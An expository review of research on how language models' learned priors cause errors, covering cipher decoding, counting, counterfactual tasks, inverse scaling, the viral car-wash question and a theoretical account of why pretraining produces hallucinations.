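In article swapping, the input and the output contain nearly the same words, so their probabilities rise and fall together. McCoy and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two probabilities with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others, but the probabilities were too closely correlated.

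They therefore ran four versions of the task on the high-probability sentences. Two began with scrambled articles and ended in normal English, and the other two did the reverse. If the probability of the input were what mattered, the versions that began in normal English should have been easier.

| Instruction | Result is normal English | Result is scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 5% |
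| Swap each article with the word after it | 62% | 57% |

GPT-4 did better in both rows when the output was normal English, as did GPT-3.5. The difference is 78 points in the first row but only 5 in the second. McCoy and colleagues conclude that output probability is the main cause, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of scrambled sentence may not be equally hard to read. The table supports their conclusion, but the second row supports it only weakly.

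### Could tokens be the problem?

Another objection is that language models process tokens, not letters, so a task about letters might be an unfair test. McCoy and colleagues asked the two GPT models to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. According to the journal version, all five models passed a test of this kind.

Spelling a familiar word is much easier than decoding a string such as "Jryy, vg jnf", which the tokeniser breaks into several unusual pieces. The test shows that the models had information about the letters in their tokens, but it doesn't show that they could use it reliably in a cipher. The experiment's design is stronger evidence against tokenisation as the explanation. The answers in the three sentence sets have the same average number of tokens, so tokenisation makes the whole task harder without obviously favouring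 one set. Word reversal and article swapping don't require the model to work with the letters inside words.

### Counting to 30 and counting to 29

McCoy and colleagues also tested the models on counting, where the answer is a number instead of a sentence. They gave the models 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100 items and asked how many items each list contained. Some lists repeated a single letter, and others contained different words.

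Longer lists are harder to count, and large numbers also tend to be rarer in text, so either could explain a drop in accuracy on longer lists. McCoy and colleagues first compared rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings match, from 0 to 1 when direction is ignored. GPT-4's accuracy at counting words had a correlation of 0.84 with how common the correct number was in web text and 0.70 with how large it was. For counting letters, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.76. In both tasks, GPT-3.5's accuracy also correlated more strongly with how common the number was than with its size.

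To control for size, they then picked every number from 1 to 100 that is at least twice as common in text as each of the two numbers below it and the two above it. There are twelve: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100. They compared each with its four neighbours, for example 30 with 28, 29, 31 and 32. The four neighbours always average to the number itself, so the two groups of lists had the same average length. Both models were much more accurate on the common numbers.

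Models can score higher on lists of 30 items than on lists of 29 without counting them more carefully. Suppose a model can tell only that a list has between 28 and 32 items, and always answers 30. It will score 100% on lists of 30 and 0% on lists of 28, 29, 31 or 32, even though its ability to count is the same in each case. A preference for round answers would produce this pattern, as the Bayesian argument predicts.

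McCoy and colleagues repeated the word-counting test with all five models, and the accuracy of many peaked at multiples of 10. Claude 3's accuracy correlated at 0.85 with the number's frequency and 0.66 with its size. Only Llama 3's accuracy followed size more closely than frequency.

### Replacing one word with a more usual one

The Bayesian argument also predicts which wrong answers a model will give. To test this, McCoy and colleagues took the 100 news sentences and changed one word in each by hand. The new word had to be grammatical, unlikely in that place, and reachable from the original by adding, removing or replacing at most two letters. They enciphered the altered sentences in rot-13 and asked the models to decode them.

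A model with a strong preference for probable text should restore the original word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did so more often than they gave the right one. This is regularisation, the replacement of a correct but unusual answer with a similar, more usual one. In these examples, GPT-4 undid the change:

| Correct decoding | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|
| a bridge of their owl | a bridge of their own |
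| their names were chanted for security reasons | their names were changed for security reasons |
| we need to collaborate with otters | we need to collaborate with others |
| a very beige responsibility | a very big responsibility |

This is better evidence for the Bayesian account than the large drops in accuracy on shuffled sentences. Grammar cannot explain it, since the correct sentences are grammatical. General difficulty with ciphers cannot explain it either, because random misreadings would seldom turn "otters" into "others". But the models didn't always regularise. GPT-4 correctly decoded the odd phrase "our mail challenge" in one sentence, but turned "relationship" into "relationships" elsewhere in it.

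The same habit is often useful. A user who types "collaborate with otters" probably meant "others", and McCoy and colleagues say they included the test more to reveal a strategy than to expose a failure. They cite an earlier experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typing error often corrected it. People make similar corrections when they read. When Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi showed people the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter", many took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also write "own" for "owl" in this test, but they didn't try it.

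### When the model can barely read the cipher

On rot-13, GPT-4's errors were usually close to the correct sentence, and its answers were off by an average of 3.4 letter changes. On rot-10, a rare cipher that GPT-4 could hardly decode, the average was 68.4, and many of the answers were well-known sayings. GPT-4 decoded one message, about a university professor who had founded a newspaper, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". It decoded another as a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog".

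This is the extreme case of the Bayesian argument. A model that can barely decode the cipher relies almost entirely on the prior, and famous quotations have an unusually high prior probability for their length.

Some errors need a different explanation because the wrong answer is less probable than the right one. In the rot-2 cipher, one message should have read "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time". GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", which is a much less probable sentence on its own. In another message, it replaced a city council with "a code breaker". McCoy and colleagues trace these errors to the instructions, which contained words such as "cipher" and "decode". A language model receives the instructions and the message as one continuous text, so a paragraph about ciphers makes words about ciphers more probable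 afterward. The prior that matters therefore depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on how common a sentence is in general.

GPT-4 rated questions as easy even after answering them incorrectly. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues used the chat interface to collect fifteen of its wrong answers to questions about counting, article swapping and rot-10. After each one, they asked the model to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

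### Does an unusual question matter as much?

To vary input probability, McCoy and colleagues ran the sentence tasks in the opposite direction, asking GPT-4 to put ordinary and odd sentences into rot-13, reverse them or translate them into Pig Latin. For acronyms, they kept the answer common and made the input words rarer.

The probability of the input had much smaller effects. GPT-4's accuracy at rot-13 encoding was 21% on the most probable sentences, 10% on the medium ones and 11% on the least probable. On the other three tasks, input probability had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4. It had a significant effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy with acronyms, but GPT-3.5 could hardly encode rot-13 at all, scoring between 2% and 5%. GPT-3.5 counted letters better than emojis, as expected, but GPT-4 counted emojis slightly better.

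McCoy and colleagues had predicted this weaker effect, because a model that has learned a general rule can apply it to a sentence it has never seen. GPT-4 did show a small sensitivity in rot-13 encoding, which they suggest may be because it had partly memorised the enciphered forms of particular words.

If that reasoning is right, input probability should matter a lot on a task with no general rule, such as recalling birthdays, since nobody can work out a person's date of birth from their name. McCoy and colleagues sorted public figures by how often their names appeared in 3.6 billion words of web text. They chose 100 people for each of four levels of fame and gave every group the same set of birthdays, so that only the names differed. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of people with at least 2,000 mentions, but for only 23% of those with 5 to 19. GPT-3.5 fell from 99% to 9%. The journal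 version reports a large effect in all five models.

Rot-13 can also be used to compare the effects of input and output. It shifts each letter by 13 places, half the alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation and differ only in the text. GPT-4 scored 51% when the output was normal English and 21% when it was cipher text. GPT-3.5 scored 21% and 2%. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input.

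The difference in token count may be a simpler explanation. The English sentences average 19.7 tokens and their enciphered versions average 46.4, so a model has more than twice as many chances to make an error when it encodes. At a constant error rate per token, GPT-4's 51% over 19.7 tokens would become 20% over 46.4, and GPT-3.5's 21% would become 2.5%, which almost exactly match the measured encoding scores. The calculation is crude, and the two explanations overlap because cipher text takes more tokens as a result of being unusual. But the comparison doesn't show that each token of cipher text was harder to produce.

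Word reversal, like the cipher, is its own inverse, but it gives better evidence for the effect of output probability because its two directions involve almost the same number of tokens. GPT-4 scored 97% when it restored a normal sentence and 86% when it reversed one. GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%.

### Measuring the prior when the input gives no clue

In all these experiments, the researchers infer the prior from errors or estimate it with GPT-2. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure it directly. Griffiths also worked on the earlier study. The team generated strings of random letters, told a model that each was text in a shift cipher, and asked for the size of the shift, from 0 to 25. Random letters are no more likely to come from one shift than another, so any consistent preference must come from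 the model or the wording of the question.

For each of 200 strings, Cheng and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible shift. They expressed these as log-ratios, the logarithm of each shift's probability divided by that of one reference shift. They then assumed that

observed log-ratios = prior + evidence from the prompt + noise

The prior is the same for every string, and with random letters the evidence term is zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution with variance σ², and the prior log-ratios have a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1, the best estimate of the prior is

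average of the observed log-ratios × 200 / (200 + σ²)

With 200 strings, this is close to a plain average, pulled slightly toward equal probabilities. Converting the log-ratios back gives a probability for each shift. The full method is more useful when prompts contain evidence of known strength, because it subtracts that evidence first. In a simulation where the prompts favoured shifts of 12 or 18, a plain average gave a distorted estimate of the prior, while the full method came close to the true prior.

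Cheng and colleagues tested three small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. None gave every shift the same probability. Both Gemma models gave more probability to a few low shifts, and the larger one gave one shift far more than the rest. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to high shifts.

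The result supports one claim of the Bayesian account, that a model prefers some answers to others before it receives any useful evidence. It doesn't show where those preferences come from. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the estimated priors with how often each shift or number occurs in text. Single-digit answers may also have an advantage in a model that writes numbers one digit at a time, and instruction tuning could have changed the preferences. The statistical uncertainty was small, but all 200 prompts used the same wording, so a different question might have produced a different prior.

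An uneven prior is not necessarily a mistake either. Real cipher texts use some shifts far more than others, and a well-calibrated predictor should give those shifts higher probability. It would be a mistake, though, to treat that preference as an answer here, because the letters provide no evidence about which shift was used. The prompt required a single integer, so "unknown" was not an acceptable answer.

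A second experiment by Cheng and colleagues did offer that choice. They took multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes from the BBQ test, using only those where the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is some form of "unknown". They estimated how each model divided its probability among the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "unknown". The standard BBQ score combines these into one number, which can hide differences in how the probability is divided. For example, the larger Gemma model had similar scores on questions about religion and disability. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown" and favored the stereotype with the rest. On disability, it gave "unknown" little probability and divided much of the remainder between the two definite answers. The smaller Gemma model often gave the stereotype and its opposite about equal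 probability and "unknown" less than half, so it showed little prejudice in either direction but was still more likely to give a definite answer than the correct one.

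## What happens when the task posed resembles a more common one?

An instruction to sort words in reverse alphabetical order differs by only one word from the much more common instruction to sort them alphabetically. The earlier Bayesian argument about the choice of answer also applies to the choice of task. McCoy and colleagues estimate that web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. If, for a given model, the word "reverse" favoured the rare task by only 50 to 1 (an invented figure), the common task would still be three times as probable.

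A model can also fail at a rare task because it has seen too few examples to learn it. Such a model could write almost anything, whereas one that does the common task instead should give that task's answer, so the wrong answers help to tell the two failures apart.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that differ in frequency but hardly at all in complexity. Every prompt specified which of the two tasks to perform.

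| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 82% (shift of 1), 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Form an acronym | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Apply a formula to a number | 33% (9/5 x + 32) | 0% (7/5 x + 31) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Put a sentence into a play language | 39% (Pig Latin) | 13% (an invented variant ending in "uv") |

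The cipher result is the most striking because GPT-4 did badly on a shift of 2 but well on shifts of 1 and 3. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and below 3% on the other 22. Frequency alone doesn't explain the ranking within the top three, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common but GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the type of document may also matter, because shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, and 13 mostly in forum posts.

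The two acronym tasks had the same answers and drew their input words from the same list, so the probability of the answer can't explain the drop from 76% to 3%. When the researchers matched the outputs of the two formulas instead of the inputs, GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the other. The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so some of that success may come from memory. Texts for international readers often give a temperature in both units, and a model could learn that 20°C is 68°F without learning the formula.

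To check whether sorting backwards is simply harder, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort numbers, because web text mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order. GPT-3.5 showed a similar contrast between numbers and words. Its score fell from 66% to 58% when it sorted numbers in descending rather than ascending order, but from 76% to 15% when it sorted words in reverse alphabetical rather than alphabetical order. Numbers differ from words, but these results make it unlikely that reversal itself caused most of the drop on words.

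The wrong answers suggest that GPT-4 sometimes substituted the more common task and sometimes failed in another way. Asked to apply the rare formula to 328, it wrote 457.6. The right answer was 490.2, and the Fahrenheit conversion would have been 622.4, so the model had not simply switched formulas. Its wrong acronyms did not match the words' first letters either. In Pig Latin, however, its errors matched a more common variant. The variants treat most words identically and differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. When the prompt called for "yay", which turns "in" into "inyay" and "of" into "ofyay", GPT-4 wrote "inay" and "ofay", which are correct in the more common variant. In one list that should have been in reverse alphabetical order, it wrote "evergreen, exalted, flagrant", which are in ordinary alphabetical order.

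### Changing one rule of a familiar task

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea by changing rules that people usually leave unstated. For example, Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so position 1 of the list "a, b, c" holds "b". The researchers described a fictional language, ThonPy, that is identical to Python except that it counts from 1, as some real languages do, so position 1 holds "a". They built counterfactual versions, as they called them, of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, chess and drawing.

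Arithmetic in base 9 works like ordinary arithmetic, except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 37 in base 9, one first adds 5 and 7. The sum is twelve, which is a nine and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 83. A model that defaulted to base 10 would write 82.

A model might fail because it ignored the changed rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked much simpler questions that still depended on the rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9, or where the bishops start on the altered chessboard. The scores below are for a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompts encouraged it to reason step by step, except on the simple base-9 questions.

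| Task and change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Simple questions about the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a program (count from 1) | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Add two-digit numbers (base 9) | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set of three cards (one matching rule changed) | 100% | 61% | 96% |

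GPT-4 could usually apply the new rule in an easy case. On chess, it correctly located every altered piece but still did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. For the programs, the gap may partly reflect accumulated errors. A model that gets the counting rule wrong one time in eleven will make errors in many programs that use the rule repeatedly, even if it never abandons the rule.

Frequency also mattered among the changed rules. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, which are both common in computing, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. With step-by-step reasoning, 16 worked examples raised the base-9 score from 39% to 88%, which suggests that prompting can elicit much of the missing ability.

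Wu and colleagues concede that some of the changed tasks may be inherently harder. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and base-9 sums have more digits on average. They also found that GPT-4 tended to do better on a changed task when it did better on the usual one. Adding longer numbers, for instance, lowered its scores in every base. They conclude that the models combine some transferable skill with procedures tied to the usual conditions.

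### When larger models do worse

If a model gives the common answer because it has learned it thoroughly, a larger model could do worse than a small one. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such cases, described in *Inverse Scaling*. They call it inverse scaling when performance on a task falls as models get better at predicting text. Of 99 entries, 11 won a prize for showing the effect across models from several companies.

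One winner, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and then supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". The experimenters compared the probabilities the model gave "heavy" and "fonder", the proverb's usual ending, so guessing would be right half the time. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as size increased. Another winner, Redefine, tells the model to redefine π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In every family, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in over half of the families it did no better than chance. People agreed with the intended answer on every example they checked from both tasks.

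McKenzie and colleagues attribute these results to a strong prior. Larger models predict the proverb's usual ending more strongly, and their ability to follow the instruction doesn't improve enough to compensate. A perfect text predictor would presumably not make this mistake, because text introduced as ending in "heavy" usually does end that way. The error comes from predicting an unusual kind of document imperfectly.

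Other winning tasks contained what McKenzie and colleagues call a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. The answer choices for "A beagle is not a type of _____?" are "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't handle the format and guesses. A larger model connects beagles with dogs but misses the "not", so it does worse than chance. A still larger model might take account of the "not" and answer correctly. Accuracy would then form a U when plotted against model size.

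*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the decline reversed in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, the curve became U-shaped or flat on all eleven. McKenzie and colleagues later obtained GPT-4's results on five tasks. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on a logical inference task where earlier large models had scored close to zero, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Neither paper tested a model newer than GPT-4. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites the contest as evidence that models can use extra capacity for misleading heuristics, and looks for similar declines when a model uses more computation to answer.

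### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because if they walk, they will arrive without the car. If the destination were a coffee shop, this would be an ordinary question, and the obvious answer would be to walk, which takes under a minute, saves fuel and avoids parking.

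*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. It also cites a test by the company Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that list reasons for walking. One reply gives difficulty in walking as the only reason to drive. The paper attributes this advice to salience bias, in which the stated distance dominates the answer and the unstated need for the car has too little influence.

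Li and colleagues measured how much each consideration counted. For seven open models, they calculated

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a coffee shop. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score:

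car-wash score ≈ coffee-shop score + constant

The constant was negative, between −2.0 and −10.1, so the need for the car pushed every model toward driving. In six of the seven, the push was too weak at short distances, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception, an open OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer largely because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its score followed the same pattern as the others, but even for coffee 10 metres away it was only +0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 for walking. Adding the model's average shift of −2.5 gives −1.6, or about 5 to 1 for driving.

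Adding log scores is the same as multiplying odds, so this resembles the earlier example in which "own" beat "owl", and it shows how a strong preference can outweigh good evidence against it. Li and colleagues describe only the models' behaviour, not the computation inside them. They also didn't measure how often text recommends walking short distances, so the models may prefer walking as much because it is usually sensible for 50 metres as because such questions are common.

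A correct answer can mislead as well. A model that answers "drive" may have noticed that the car is needed, or it may just favour driving. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the right action. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. They tested ten models and compared how often each chose the more demanding action when the situation required it and when it didn't. The difference between the two rates is the model's selectivity, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. Five of the results were:

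| | Demanding action when required | Demanding action when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. All ten models chose the demanding action when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a real need for it, so they erred more often through excessive caution than by taking the tempting shortcut.

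The models did worst on questions like the car wash one, in which some object has to be at the destination. They chose the right action 73% of the time on these, compared with at least 92% on other kinds of question. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues warn that models may have since seen the viral question in training. If so, they could memorise "drive" as the answer and might give it even to someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.

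### Prompts that change the answer

The failure is very sensitive to the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question, with a distance of 100 metres, twenty times under each of six conditions. With no further instructions, the model never recommended driving. A template that made it set out the situation, task, action and result raised the rate to 85%. Telling it about the user's car, location and parking raised the rate only to 30%, and combining all the additions raised it to 100%.

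*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template alone, the model answered correctly all 100 times and mentioned in every reply that the car had to be there. With the same template inside two longer prompts of the kind used in real products, it answered correctly 0% and 30% of the time. The model could evidently work out the answer, but whether it did depended on the surrounding text.

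Driving was always correct in these experiments, so a prompt could have raised the score just by making the model more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three general prompts on four models with their paired questions. One of the prompts asked the model to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Their prompts differed from Jo's template, and the replies that mention the car suggest that the template did more than encourage driving. However, the template's effect on questions where walking is right is unknown.

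### Recitation or a charitable reading

A model that gives the usual answer may be reciting it, or it may have taken the odd wording for a mistake. The second explanation is plausible in some cases, such as the earlier examples in which a model changed "otters" to "others" or corrected a typo in a sentence it was supposed to repeat exactly. McKenzie and colleagues found that, in two model families, training on human preferences or highly rated responses made models worse at repeating text exactly. Such training may well teach a model to tidy up text. Even in the car-wash question, a model might reasonably infer that the car is already there, since the person presumably knows that a car wash requires a car.

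An instruction to redefine π, or a prompt that introduces a fictional programming language, is much harder to read as a slip. The altered card game in Wu and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct test, because Wu and colleagues warned in the prompt that the game was not the original and had a "tweaked rule". GPT-4's score still fell from 100% to 61% with step-by-step reasoning, and to 21% without it. Wu and colleagues did not report a version without the warning, so the warning's effect is unknown. The new rule may also be harder, since it allows two numbers on the third card instead of one.

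Most of the failures on the car wash question look more like oversight than a charitable assumption that the car was already there. A reader who assumed this would probably mention it. With one of the two longer prompts tested in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, none of Sonnet 4.6's 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the other, seven did, but only two of those counted as recommending driving. The researchers identified such replies by searching for set phrases, which could miss some wordings.

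Li and colleagues also tried adding a clause that stated the hidden requirement. This raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct answers by 16 percentage points, and raised the rate by at most 7 points for models that seldom missed the requirement. An irrelevant clause of similar length had almost no effect. These results are consistent with the models having overlooked the requirement, but a reader who had charitably assumed the question meant something else would also change the answer after such a clarification. A cleaner test would give a model the same altered puzzle with and without a statement that the wording is intentional, but none of these studies made that comparison.

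Recitation is the better explanation when a task explicitly changes the rules, and charitable interpretation is still a good explanation when a model corrects typing errors. Neither explains the unnecessary caution in Li and colleagues' pairs.

Recitation could have several causes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys work on models that keep following learned patterns after the context has changed. Some researchers attribute this to next-token training, which rewards completing patterns, while others attribute it to the attention mechanism, which may spread attention too thinly on complex tasks.

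In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) used requests with no single right answer to trace habitual answers through training. Asked for a random popular butterfly, an instruction-tuned version of the open model Olmo-3 named the monarch 30 times out of 30, and it did the same for 93% of reworded requests, such as one for a butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Its most common random number, 42, fell from 73% of answers to 13% when the wording changed. Across four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, only about a quarter of such habits survived rewording. In Olmo-3, habits that survived rewording appeared on 9.8% of requests after pretraining and 12.6% after all post-training, while habits that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

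## Why does learning from text produce plausible falsehoods?

When a model decodes a cipher or sorts a list, the prompt contains everything that determines the answer. But the answer to a factual question has to come from training, and the model may never have seen it there. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

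Researchers call a language model's plausible but false statements hallucinations. Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretrained models would hallucinate even if every sentence in that text were true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, traces the errors to pretraining and their persistence to the way developers test models.

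### Turning a text generator into a fact checker

The proof starts from a set of plausible texts, such as all the statements one could make about people's birthdays. It divides them into valid statements, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements. The model gives every statement a probability, and err is the total probability it gives to the statements in E, which is how often it writes something false when it samples from its own probabilities.

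Suppose a yes-or-no test asks whether a statement is true. Each item is equally likely to be a true statement drawn from the same source as the training text or a false one picked at random from E, the set of errors. Any language model can be used to classify these statements. A statement is labeled "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and "error" otherwise. The share of statements mislabeled this way is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". Random guessing would give 0.5.

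Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. One is to accept a false statement. Each false statement has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of appearing in the test, but the model writes the ones it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high.

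The other way to fail is to reject true statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. True statements can't fill that 30%, because at most |V| of them fall below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. False statements must make up the rest.

For questions, the theorem uses the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model misclassifies 30% of the test items and δ is 0.02 (both figures are invented), then

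err ≥ 2 × 0.3 − 2/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.57

so the model must give a false answer at least 57% of the time.

The theorem has to allow for models that never err, and Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check it against a few in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, lecture notes from MIT. A perfect copy of the true distribution makes no errors and passes the validity test almost perfectly. A model that always writes "I don't know" also makes no errors, but it fails the validity test on nearly every true statement. Because real text seldom consists of that sentence, the model's δ is close to 1, and the bound drops to about zero.

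Suppose a model only repeats its training statements, and those statements cover 80% of what people write. The model rejects the other 20% in the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. All of its output lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so δ is 0.2, which cancels 2 × err_iiv. The model avoids falsehoods, but it is a very bad predictor because it gives zero probability to every true statement it hasn't seen.

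### Birthdays that appear once

The theorem only matters if err_iiv is large, and for some facts it has to be. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses birthdays to show why. If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, the trained model can't depend on it, so one can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. However the model sorts the 365 dates into valid and invalid, its expected error rate on that person is then exactly one half, no better than guessing.

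To estimate how often such people come up, we can use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that have occurred exactly once. If a collection has 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about someone who isn't in the collection.

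Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to put a lower bound on hallucination. The later papers add questions and the option of abstaining. If sr is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found only once, then with 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The correction terms can matter, though. With a billion training examples and a δ of 0.02, the guaranteed minimum is about 17%. With a million examples it is only 6%.

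In the theory, the model may correctly reproduce every birthday that appeared exactly once in its training data. The number of these birthdays serves only to estimate how many were missing from the data, which the model can get right only by luck.

Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model that has seen enough English can recognise "Greatings" as an error without having seen that misspelling before. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled examples, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many examples it has.

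The result also explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since nearly every capital appears many times in the training text. But it doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, a notorious kind of hallucination. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear repeatedly, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. They suggest that the network may instead lack the capacity to store them all.

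Miscounting letters is another failure of this kind. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### Matching how often people answer

The errors remain even if the training text includes plenty of honest "I don't know"s, a case the proof already covers. A calibrated model learns how often a certain kind of text gives an answer, and it answers at the same rate about people it has no information on.

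Suppose that 90% of replies to birthday questions in the training text give a date and 10% say "I don't know". The people who gave dates mostly knew them. When asked about a person who doesn't appear in that text, a calibrated model still assigns 90% of its probability to dates, spread evenly over the year, and 10% to "I don't know". When sampled, it gives a date nine times out of ten, and the date is almost always wrong.

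The most probable answer in this example is "I don't know", though, at 10%, while each date has about 0.25%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it could still produce a date if the 90% of replies that give one all start with "Born on". The theorem is about errors under plain sampling, so it doesn't directly give an error rate for a chatbot that uses another decoding rule.

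Kalai and Vempala illustrate the conflict between predicting and informing with an invented sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a chatbot that produces the whole sentence unprompted has almost certainly made it up. If half of all such reports appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model would make up about half of the ones it writes.

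### How well do the assumptions hold?

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and there is reason to expect this when a model is trained with log loss. Suppose 65% of real text lies above the threshold but only 60% of the model's output does. Multiplying every probability above the threshold by a number slightly greater than 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which the loss changes under this adjustment is exactly δ. A large δ therefore means that a simple adjustment would still reduce the model's loss. Nakkiran and colleagues made a similar argument about overconfidence on whole classes of questions.

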